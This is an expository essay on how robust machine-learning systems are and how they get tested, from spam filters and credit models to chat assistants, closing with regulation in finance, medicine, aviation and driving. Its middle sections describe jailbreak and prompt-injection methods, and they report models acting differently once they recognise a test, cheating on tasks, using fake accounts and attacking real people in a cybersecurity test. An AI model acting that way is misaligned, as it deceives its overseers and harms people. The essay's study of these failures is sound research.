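A spam filter fails when it lets spam through or blocks a genuine message, and people mostly agree on which messages are spam. Developers want a chat assistant to avoid harmful replies, but "harmful" has no precise definition. An explanation of how a door lock works could help a locksmith or a burglar. Some failures are still clear. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the assistant will read. If the instructions are to forward private files, testers can check whether the assistant forwarded them.

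An attacker's changes to a general-purpose model's input also have no natural limit. Image tests need a limit, called an attack budget, because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so testers allow only changes too small to alter the right answer. But a rule that an assistant must never give instructions for building a bomb applies whatever the user types, so any text is a permitted attack. An input that gets round a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. It still isn't obvious which attacks should count. For example, asking an assistant to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

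Attackers who can download a model may also be able to retrain it. This wouldn't count as an attack on a spam filter, since it would only ruin the attacker's own copy. But an attacker who retrains an assistant can succeed by getting dangerous information from it, even if the model no longer works properly otherwise.

Finding the worst input is harder too. A linear spam filter's weights show which word would best help a message evade it, and an image network's gradient shows which way to shift every pixel. Text can't be shifted by small amounts. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten of them to a message. There is also no formula for harm whose gradient an attack could follow. Automated attacks therefore optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the model opens its reply by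 agreeing to help, and they often produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues cite evidence that people, using methods such as role play and long conversations, still find worse failures than software does.

The difficulty of testing general-purpose models also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs new, strong attacks, and developers of assistants mostly have only attacks that are already known.

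Testers can score a spam filter by counting its mistakes. To score an assistant, they must judge each reply, and they usually use another language model to do this. Such judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. They can also miss harmful replies. If a developer filters an assistant's replies with a model similar to the judge, the assistant can get a nearly perfect score while still producing harmful replies that both models miss.

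A defence must also leave the assistant useful. An assistant that refuses every request is perfectly safe, just as a model that approves every loan is perfectly robust. Measuring clean accuracy is enough to detect this problem in a classifier, but no single figure can measure the usefulness of an assistant with thousands of uses.

It is also harder to know whether a general-purpose model has already seen the test data. The lender can hold back 1,000 loans and be sure that the model has never seen them. Language models train on much of the internet, and developers rarely publish exactly what the training data contains, so outsiders often can't tell whether it included a test question. Companies also update their assistants without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

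### Objections to the argument

One objection is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy ones. Limits on how much an attacker could change an image's pixels were always a simplification, and real spammers never kept to such limits. Researchers could invent similar toy problems for language models, for example by allowing only jailbreaks of a fixed length, but have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can measure it exactly. But for scientific understanding, they want narrow, clearly defined problems, because researchers who can't make progress on those have little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

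Another objection is that assistants have an easier task than classifiers. An image model must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, whereas an assistant only has to never explain how to make explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a harmful request can be split into questions that each look harmless. This seems right for information but is less convincing for a single forbidden action, such as paying a stranger, which is much easier to recognise.

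Some companies use several layers of safeguards to make failures rare, without expecting any one layer to be perfect. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test such complicated and secret systems.

The best-supported objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may generally be true of typical attacks, but say the worst case has barely improved. Studies of model size and reasoning time help show how far that is right.

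### Does size help?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided the problem of defining failure by turning language models into classifiers. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task, such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. Their main family of models, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

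The strongest attack Howe and colleagues used added ten tokens to the end of a message. It used the gradient to find promising single-token swaps, tested them, kept the best and repeated the process. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original message correctly.

The largest Pythia model had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its accuracy on unaltered emails was only about one percentage point higher (at least 99.0%, compared with at least 98.0%). The effect of size on robustness depended on the task. With film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. With spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. When the task was to say whether the first word of a message was longer than the second,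 size made no clear difference.

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered messages usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation because each example takes more to process.

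Howe and colleagues also tested whether this training protected a model when the attacker put the ten tokens somewhere else in the message. When the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained less from the training. When the tokens came at the start, which was less like the attack used in training, no model of any size was reliably protected.

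The attacker still had an advantage at every model size studied. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own computation. The advantage shrank as models grew, so attacks might eventually require more computation than defence if the trend continued well beyond 12 billion parameters.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how the risk from jailbreaks of chat models rises with the attacker's computation, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger versions took more computation to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not necessarily improve as much. Part of the extra computation comes from running a bigger model for each attempt.

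### Does more reasoning help?

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them do more of it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning made two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They did not train either model against the attacks.

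In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might fill the passage with examples of wrong answers to get the model to copy the pattern and answer "42". More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In another test, the model looked up an answer on a web page containing planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, these attacks also failed in most settings.

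Extra reasoning helped where everyone could agree on what counted as failure, but the results were different for requests that might help someone cause harm. An automated attacker, itself a language model, could reword each request up to 25 times and learn from its failures. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question that the assistant's rules allowed it to answer, but the judge still compared the reply with the original harmful request. Rando and colleagues describe this difficulty.

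Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much reasoning the model was doing. The testers had to find 20 working attacks at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |
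| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |

An attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. But the middle levels hardly differed, and the testers found their 20 attacks at every level.

The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning could also make smaller open models more robust. But when the attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely explanation is that a longer text has more chances to include something harmful.

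*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. In its image experiments, less robust models also benefited when the attack budget was small enough. These results suggest longer reasoning works best alongside adversarial training and can't replace it.

### Fewer successes, but no upper limit

Attacks on assistants now take longer. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

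An attack that usually fails can still be a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying. At the highest reasoning level in OpenAI's test, a successful attack took 22.6 attempts on average. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 4.4%, and someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because people learn from their failures.

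Testing alone can't put an upper limit on an attacker's success. Suppose a tester tries n attacks and they all fail. If p is the true success rate, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But this bound holds only for attacks drawn at random from the same source, and a real attacker will look for one that the tester didn't think of.

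A proof like the one behind the lender's certified accuracy would close this gap. Such a proof needs an attack budget and an exact definition of failure, and nobody has either for an assistant's harmful replies.

The field has therefore made progress, if progress includes making attacks harder, since many attackers will give up if an attack takes hours instead of minutes. The claim that there has been no progress is much closer to the truth for guarantees, because none of these studies gives a limit that would hold against a determined attacker with a new idea.

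### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way afterwards. The simplicity of the lender's logistic regression partly guarantees this. It applies the same eleven numbers to every application, so two applications with the same ten facts get the same score, whether they come from a test file or a customer. The formula can't respond to being tested, although the customers may change.

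Many language models now work as agents, which take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Testers can't safely give an untested agent access to real bank accounts, so they build a simulated setting, which may contain clues that it isn't real. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings for Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

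Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of tests and recognises 90% of all the tests as tests. This result is consistent with different rates of misbehaviour in real use. If recognition makes no difference, 1% is a reasonable estimate. If the agent always behaves well when it recognises a test, all its failures come from the other 10% of tests, and it might misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

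A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the card for giving little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need both facts to correct the test results for the model's awareness.

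Experiments on the effect have had conflicting results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, although models that behave better when they think they are being tested would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misjudged the purpose of the test.

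*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, on Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.2. The task included a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as a benchmark cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Awareness of a test may therefore affect one model but not its predecessor, so developers need to measure the effect again for each release.

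Improvement can also be hard to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on a security incident. The improvement might come from better training or from the newer models recognising the test.

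During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real.

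### Using capable models as testers

The abilities that make a general-purpose model hard to test can also make it good at testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes an audit in which one model sets up a simulated situation and probes the model under study, and another scores the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios, and a single session could include dozens of conversations. A human team would struggle to cover as much for every new release. An AI programming tool also helped write one of the best verifiers for small networks.

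Anthropic lists several blind spots in the audit, including limited coverage of very long tasks and flaws in the simulated computers that may reveal to the model that it is being tested. It also says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. An earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, was both an investigator and the judge, so the audit could miss problems that Mythos 5 shares with the model being tested. But a tester doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it tests. When Anthropic checked its training tasks for loopholes, weaker models given much more computing time found more of the loopholes that stronger models later identified.

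A broad model can also cope with some inputs that defeat a narrow one. Spammers got past linear filters by misspelling suspicious words, but a language model trained on a lot of misspelt text can often still recognise them. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on unusually difficult photographs, and on photographs whose pixel values attackers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a different model. Longer reasoning generally improved its accuracy on both sets. The experiment didn't test alterations designed specifically for o1, which are usually much harder to withstand.

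The breadth of a general-purpose model also gives spammers a new way to attack it. An email can include instructions telling the language model that filters it to mark the message as safe. A filter that only counts words can't follow instructions, so this attack doesn't work on it.

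## Choosing a model for high-stakes use

Whether a word-counting spam filter outperforms a language model depends partly on which attacks arrive and how often. The lender's choice between a logistic regression and a neural network also depends on how many applicants cheat, and simple algebra gives the number at which the better choice changes.

### The break-even share of attacks

Suppose attackers alter a share p of the inputs. Let e be a model's error rate on unaltered inputs and r its error rate on attacked ones, with s marking the simpler model and c the more complex one. The overall error rates are

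- simpler model: (1 − p)e_s + p·r_s
- complex model: (1 − p)e_c + p·r_c

The two are equal when (1 − p)(e_s − e_c) = p(r_c − r_s). The left side is what the simpler model loses on honest inputs, and the right side is what it saves on attacked ones. Solving for p gives

p = (e_s − e_c) / [(r_c − r_s) + (e_s − e_c)].

If the logistic regression gets 12% of honest applications and 30% of attacked ones wrong, and the network gets 8% and 70% wrong, the two models make the same number of mistakes when the share of attacked applications is p = 0.04 / (0.40 + 0.04), or about 9%. At that share, each model makes about 136 mistakes per 1,000 applications. The network makes fewer mistakes if attacks are rarer, and the logistic regression makes fewer if they are more common.

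The table applies the same formula to Yadav and colleagues' measured results for kernel machines and for WideResNet, a large network without adversarial training.

| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Kernel machine's errors, honest → attacked | Network's errors, honest → attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8/255 | 13.0% → 27.7% | 6.4% → 99.98% | 8% |
| Japanese characters, 8/255 | 7.4% → 13.3% | 1.4% → 5.0% | None |
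| Japanese characters, 20/255 | 7.4% → 30.5% | 1.4% → 69.3% | 13% |

In the middle row the network is better with or without an attack, so no share of attacks would favour the kernel machine.

The formula can also compare two networks. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network misclassifies 6.3% of photographs without an attack and 26.3% under attack. The best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5% without an attack, but probably almost 100% under attack. The robust network is therefore the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the photographs.

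A lender can estimate p by checking the documents behind a random sample of applications. In a hospital's X-ray department, p is probably close to zero. For a spam filter, p could be very high, because roughly half of all email is spam and spammers try to get past the filter.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats p, the share of applicants who attack the model, as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. With the lender's figures, the error rate is 12% + 0.18p for the logistic regression and 8% + 0.62p for the network. If the network is known to be easy to fool, it might attract attacks from 10% of applicants while the regression attracts 5%. The regression then has the lower error rate, 12.9% against 14.2%. But if the lender publishes the regression's formula and 15% of applicants start gaming it, its error rate rises to 14.7%, slightly worse than the network's 14.2%.

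Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose a bad loan costs $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $1,000 in lost interest. If a quarter of ordinary mistakes are bad loans, an ordinary mistake costs $2,000 on average. A successful attack always produces a bad loan, because nobody cheats in order to be refused. Weighting each error by its cost gives

p = (0.04 × 2,000) / (0.40 × 5,000 + 0.04 × 2,000) = 80 / 2,080,

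or about 4%, less than half the unweighted figure.

The financial cost of an attack is hard to measure. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small credit-scoring network by shifting each input by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation. The network's AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount at stake and by the share of that amount the lender would lose. The attack changes only the applications, so the 5% must come from the network's estimates of default. It pushes those estimates in whichever direction is wrong, which makes many good borrowers look risky. Real fraudsters would make themselves look safer, so the calculated loss would fall while the actual loss rose.

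Costs also determine the best cutoff. The lender should refuse an applicant when the expected cost of a default exceeds the expected cost of a wrongful refusal. With the costs above, that means refusing anyone whose probability of default exceeds 1,000/6,000, or 17%. Baviskar's formula puts the cost of a default in the numerator instead, which would raise the cutoff to 83%, and the lender would approve many applicants who would probably default.

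The last problem is that r may be underestimated. It is exact for a logistic regression, but for a network it is only a lower limit without a proof. If a stronger attack raised the network's r from 70% to 90%, the break-even share would fall from 9% to 6%. Underestimating r can also make the conventional model look better than it is. If that model were a tree ensemble and a better attack raised its r from 30% to 60%, the break-even share would rise from 9% to 29%.

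### Credit

From 2011 until April 2026, the main US guidance on banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators then replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a bank's logistic regression, boosted trees and small networks, but not to large language models.

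The guidance says a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, but it also tells banks to consider how much depends on the model. A logistic regression used to decide every mortgage application may need closer checking than a neural network used to rank marketing leads.

Banks should also show that a model's design is sound. Where the theory behind a model is hard to examine, the guidance says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore support the design of a neural network by comparing it with a logistic regression on the same loans. The comparison would also show how much accuracy the extra complexity adds.

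The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have written their own material. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September.

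US lenders are legally required to tell refused applicants why. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't prescribe a method for finding them, but it describes two acceptable ones. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed.

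With a logistic regression, it is easy to explain why an applicant fell short. Fact j contributes wⱼ(xⱼ − aⱼ) to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of those who just passed, where wⱼ is the fact's weight, xⱼ is the applicant's value and aⱼ is the average value in that group.

| Fact | Weight | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
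| Missed payments | −3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.2 |
| Debt | −2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| Income | +2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.1 |

The lender would list missed payments first and debt second. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

A neural network has no separate score for each fact about an applicant, but lenders can use Shapley values to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. In a logistic regression with independent facts, a fact's Shapley value for the log-odds is its coefficient times its difference from the average among the applicants the lender compares against. Shapley values are harder to check for a network. Suppose a network would accept an applicant with either high debt or a recent job, but refuses one with both. Shapley values can attribute the refusal partly to each fact, and the lender would be accurate in naming both as reasons. When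 ten facts interact, though, the lender has no simple set of scores to check the listed reasons against.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the underlying law and regulation still require accurate reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three later changes to the regulation, effective from July 2026, and none concerns refusal notices.

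### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration classifies medical software by its intended use and the harm a mistake could cause, and does not require any particular kind of model. By mid-2025, its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology, where neural networks have their largest advantage.

If nobody can interpret a model, a clinical trial is the main evidence that it works. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. A study tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, the kind of clinic that would use it. The software identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The much simpler Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, was already in use at hundreds of hospitals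 when researchers at Michigan published an independent test of it.

Retraining is a further problem because the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the trial. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the original application. The plan sets out what will change, how the manufacturer will test each new version and what might go wrong. If the FDA approves it, changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. The same rule covers a refitted logistic regression and a retrained network, but the regression is much easier to review. A reviewer can compare the eleven old weights with the eleven new ones and work out which patients would get a different answer. For a network, the reviewer has to run both versions on a large set of cases, which may not include those where the answer changed.

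The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a US law, comes close to favouring readable models because it exempts some software from FDA regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A readable risk formula meets that condition more easily than a network does. But the exemption has other conditions, and it excludes anything that analyses medical images. The FDA's 2022 guidance also listed software that warns of possible sepsis as an example of a regulated device, so using a readable formula would not exempt such a product.

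Another way to limit the risk is to give machine learning only one part of a job, which engineers can then test against a clear standard. Most designers of surgical robots do this, using machine learning for a task such as identifying organs or tracking instruments. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, finds that some groups, however, are exploring robots that learn a whole operation.

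### Aviation

The traditional standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, suits neither kind of learned model well. It requires developers to trace every line of code back to a written requirement and, for the most critical software, to test every condition that affects a branch in the program.

A learned decision tree can fit this process reasonably well. Written as code, the lender's six-level tree has up to 63 tests and 64 outcomes. Developers need at least one input for each outcome to reach them all, and an engineer can ask for the reason behind each threshold. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. A few inputs are enough to run every line, but developers learn almost nothing from them about how the network will respond to other inputs. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which no written requirement specifies individually.

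In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, with consultation open until February 2026. The proposal would require developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and test the trained model separately from the process that produced it. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. It applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning generally, so a tree ensemble would face the same requirements as a neural network. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

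Two industry standards bodies in aviation, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE, are jointly developing a matching standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first version concentrates on supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, so regulators don't have to approve a model that changes in flight.

Proofs could provide some of the evidence. In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, studied a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. The estimate should not rise as signs of damage increase, and a verifier can check this over a whole range of readings. Verification works best for networks about the size of ACAS Xu's, for which verifiers have settled every competition query.

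### Driving

A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists, signs and traffic cones from camera, laser and radar data. No conventional model can do this well enough. The National Academies report shows that deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26% to less than 3%. The 26% came from conventional classifiers using image features that engineers had designed. Nobody would put a system with that error rate in charge of a car. The break-even formula is of little use here because the developer's choice is between a network and a human driver.

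Waymo has the longest record of driverless operation in the United States. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure is Waymo's own, but it is based on far more driving than any test track could provide.

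On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

These two facts are compatible. Injury crashes are common enough to estimate their rate in a large fleet, which mostly reflects ordinary traffic. A police blockade on a freeway is rare, and a car can respond badly to one without affecting the crash statistics. The National Academies report describes a similar contrast in drone racing. A drone controlled by a trained network beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed the drones after the organisers changed the course slightly.

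Death rates are harder to measure than injury rates because deaths are rarer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have only now driven about that far. Each major change to the software also makes the older miles less reliable as evidence of how safe the current version is.

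### Does any rule name a model family?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to several of these fields. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

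*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links the Act's robustness requirement to distribution shift and its cybersecurity requirement to deliberate attacks. A lender would need evidence that a model meets both. Accuracy on applications from a new region would help show robustness, and accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) would help show cybersecurity. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum for either.

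Lenders have more time than they expected to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those requirements were due to apply. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the requirements, including Article 15, now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Act does not class software for detecting financial fraud as high-risk, although attackers have an obvious reason to target it.

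Technical standards are supposed to clarify what counts as "appropriate", but most of them are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The new deadlines apply whether or not the others are ready.

The Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and cars to transport law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendments moved machinery into the same group, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly.

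None of these rules requires a conventional model or bans a neural network. The closest thing to an exception is in the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Under these, linear and logistic regression can fall outside the Act in some uses because they do little more than basic data processing. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender that relied on the guidelines to avoid Article 15 altogether would be taking a considerable risk.

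The rules affect the choice indirectly, by requiring some kinds of evidence. A logistic regression gives exact reasons for each refusal and an exact worst case. A network's developer has to produce substitutes, such as trials, comparisons and attack tests, and these cost money. If a network gives a bank 26 more correct decisions in 1,000, the extra accuracy may easily cover that cost, though it may not on a small portfolio.

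### A simple supervisor for a complex controller

Engineers sometimes avoid the choice by using both kinds of system. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs a machine and a simple, well-tested one takes over when safety is at risk. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller used new software written for that aircraft and whose second controller was based on the older 747's control laws.

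The design needs a set S of safe states, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine out of danger. A supervisor applies the same steps many times a second:

1. It reads the machine's current state and the complex controller's proposed action.
2. It calculates every state that the action could lead to before the next check.
3. If all of those states are in S, it allows the action.
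4. If any of them is outside S, it hands control to the simple controller.

If the machine starts in S, it stays in S, because allowed actions lead only to states in S and the simple controller keeps the machine there. This proof holds for any complex controller, even a network with a billion weights that an attacker has completely taken over.

A car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75, metres to stop. If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the next check, a tenth of a second later, the car would cover 1.51 metres, reach 15.2 metres per second and then need 19.25 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore allows the acceleration if the obstacle is at least 20.76 metres away, and brakes otherwise. This simple calculation protects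 the car from any mistake the network makes about when to brake. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driving-technology company Mobileye, extended this kind of rule to moving traffic.

The guarantee depends on the supervisor having the correct distance to the obstacle, so a supervisor is much more useful if it has its own sensors. If the distance comes from the same network that failed to detect a pedestrian, the supervisor will treat the road as empty. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had switched it off while the software was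 driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17.

Some machines also lack a safe state that is easy to reach. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. A cautious supervisor may take over so often that its operators disable it. A supervisor also enforces only the rules someone wrote, so a rule about stopping distances would not have kept Waymo's cars out of an empty construction zone.

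The lender could use the same design by letting a network rank applicants while a fixed rule refuses any loan that would take total debt above 45% of income. Fooling the network would not get a loan past that rule. An applicant could still hide a debt, so the debt figure should come from a credit bureau rather than the application form. Developers of chat assistants can likewise require a person's approval before any payment leaves an account, even though they can't list every harmful sentence the assistant might write.

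### A simple model on top of learned features

The other mixed design puts the simple model at the end. A network turns a picture into a list of perhaps 500 numbers, h(x), and a logistic regression makes the decision from them: s = w·h(x) + b. Most image classifiers already end in a layer like this, but here the developer trains or inspects it separately.

Retraining only the last layer of a neural network can correct some errors with little computation. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. It was about 75% accurate on the hardest group of test pictures, where the two did not match. The researchers then kept the network's features and retrained only the last layer on a smaller set in which the background did not predict the type of bird. Accuracy on the hardest group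 rose to about 93%. The network had already learned what the birds looked like, but its last layer had given too much weight to the background.

The simple last step provides much less protection against attack. To reverse a decision, an attacker has to move the features by |s|/‖w‖₂, as for any linear model. But a tiny change to the picture may move the features a long way. If the network can stretch a change by a factor of at most L, the decision is safe against any ℓ2 change to the picture smaller than

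|s| / (L‖w‖₂).

Suppose s is 2, ‖w‖₂ is 1, and each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 3. The easily proved value of L is then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the guarantee covers changes of only about 0.00003. Some researchers build networks that can't stretch changes, so L is 1 and the guarantee rises to 2, but such networks are usually less accurate.

Reusing a public network adds another weakness. In 2018 Bolun Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker with a copy of the network can alter a picture until the features the network computes for it match those of a different picture. Any model built on those features will then tend to treat the two pictures alike, so the attacker doesn't need to see that model.

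The last step is easy to interpret only if people can understand its inputs. In 2020 Koh and colleagues trained networks to report signs that doctors recognise in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs, and a simple model then graded the arthritis from those signs. A doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct that entry and get a new grade. Similarly, IDx-DR uses separate detectors for visible signs of eye disease, and another classifier combines their results. This lets people check how the signs lead to a diagnosis, but they still have to trust the network to find the signs correctly.

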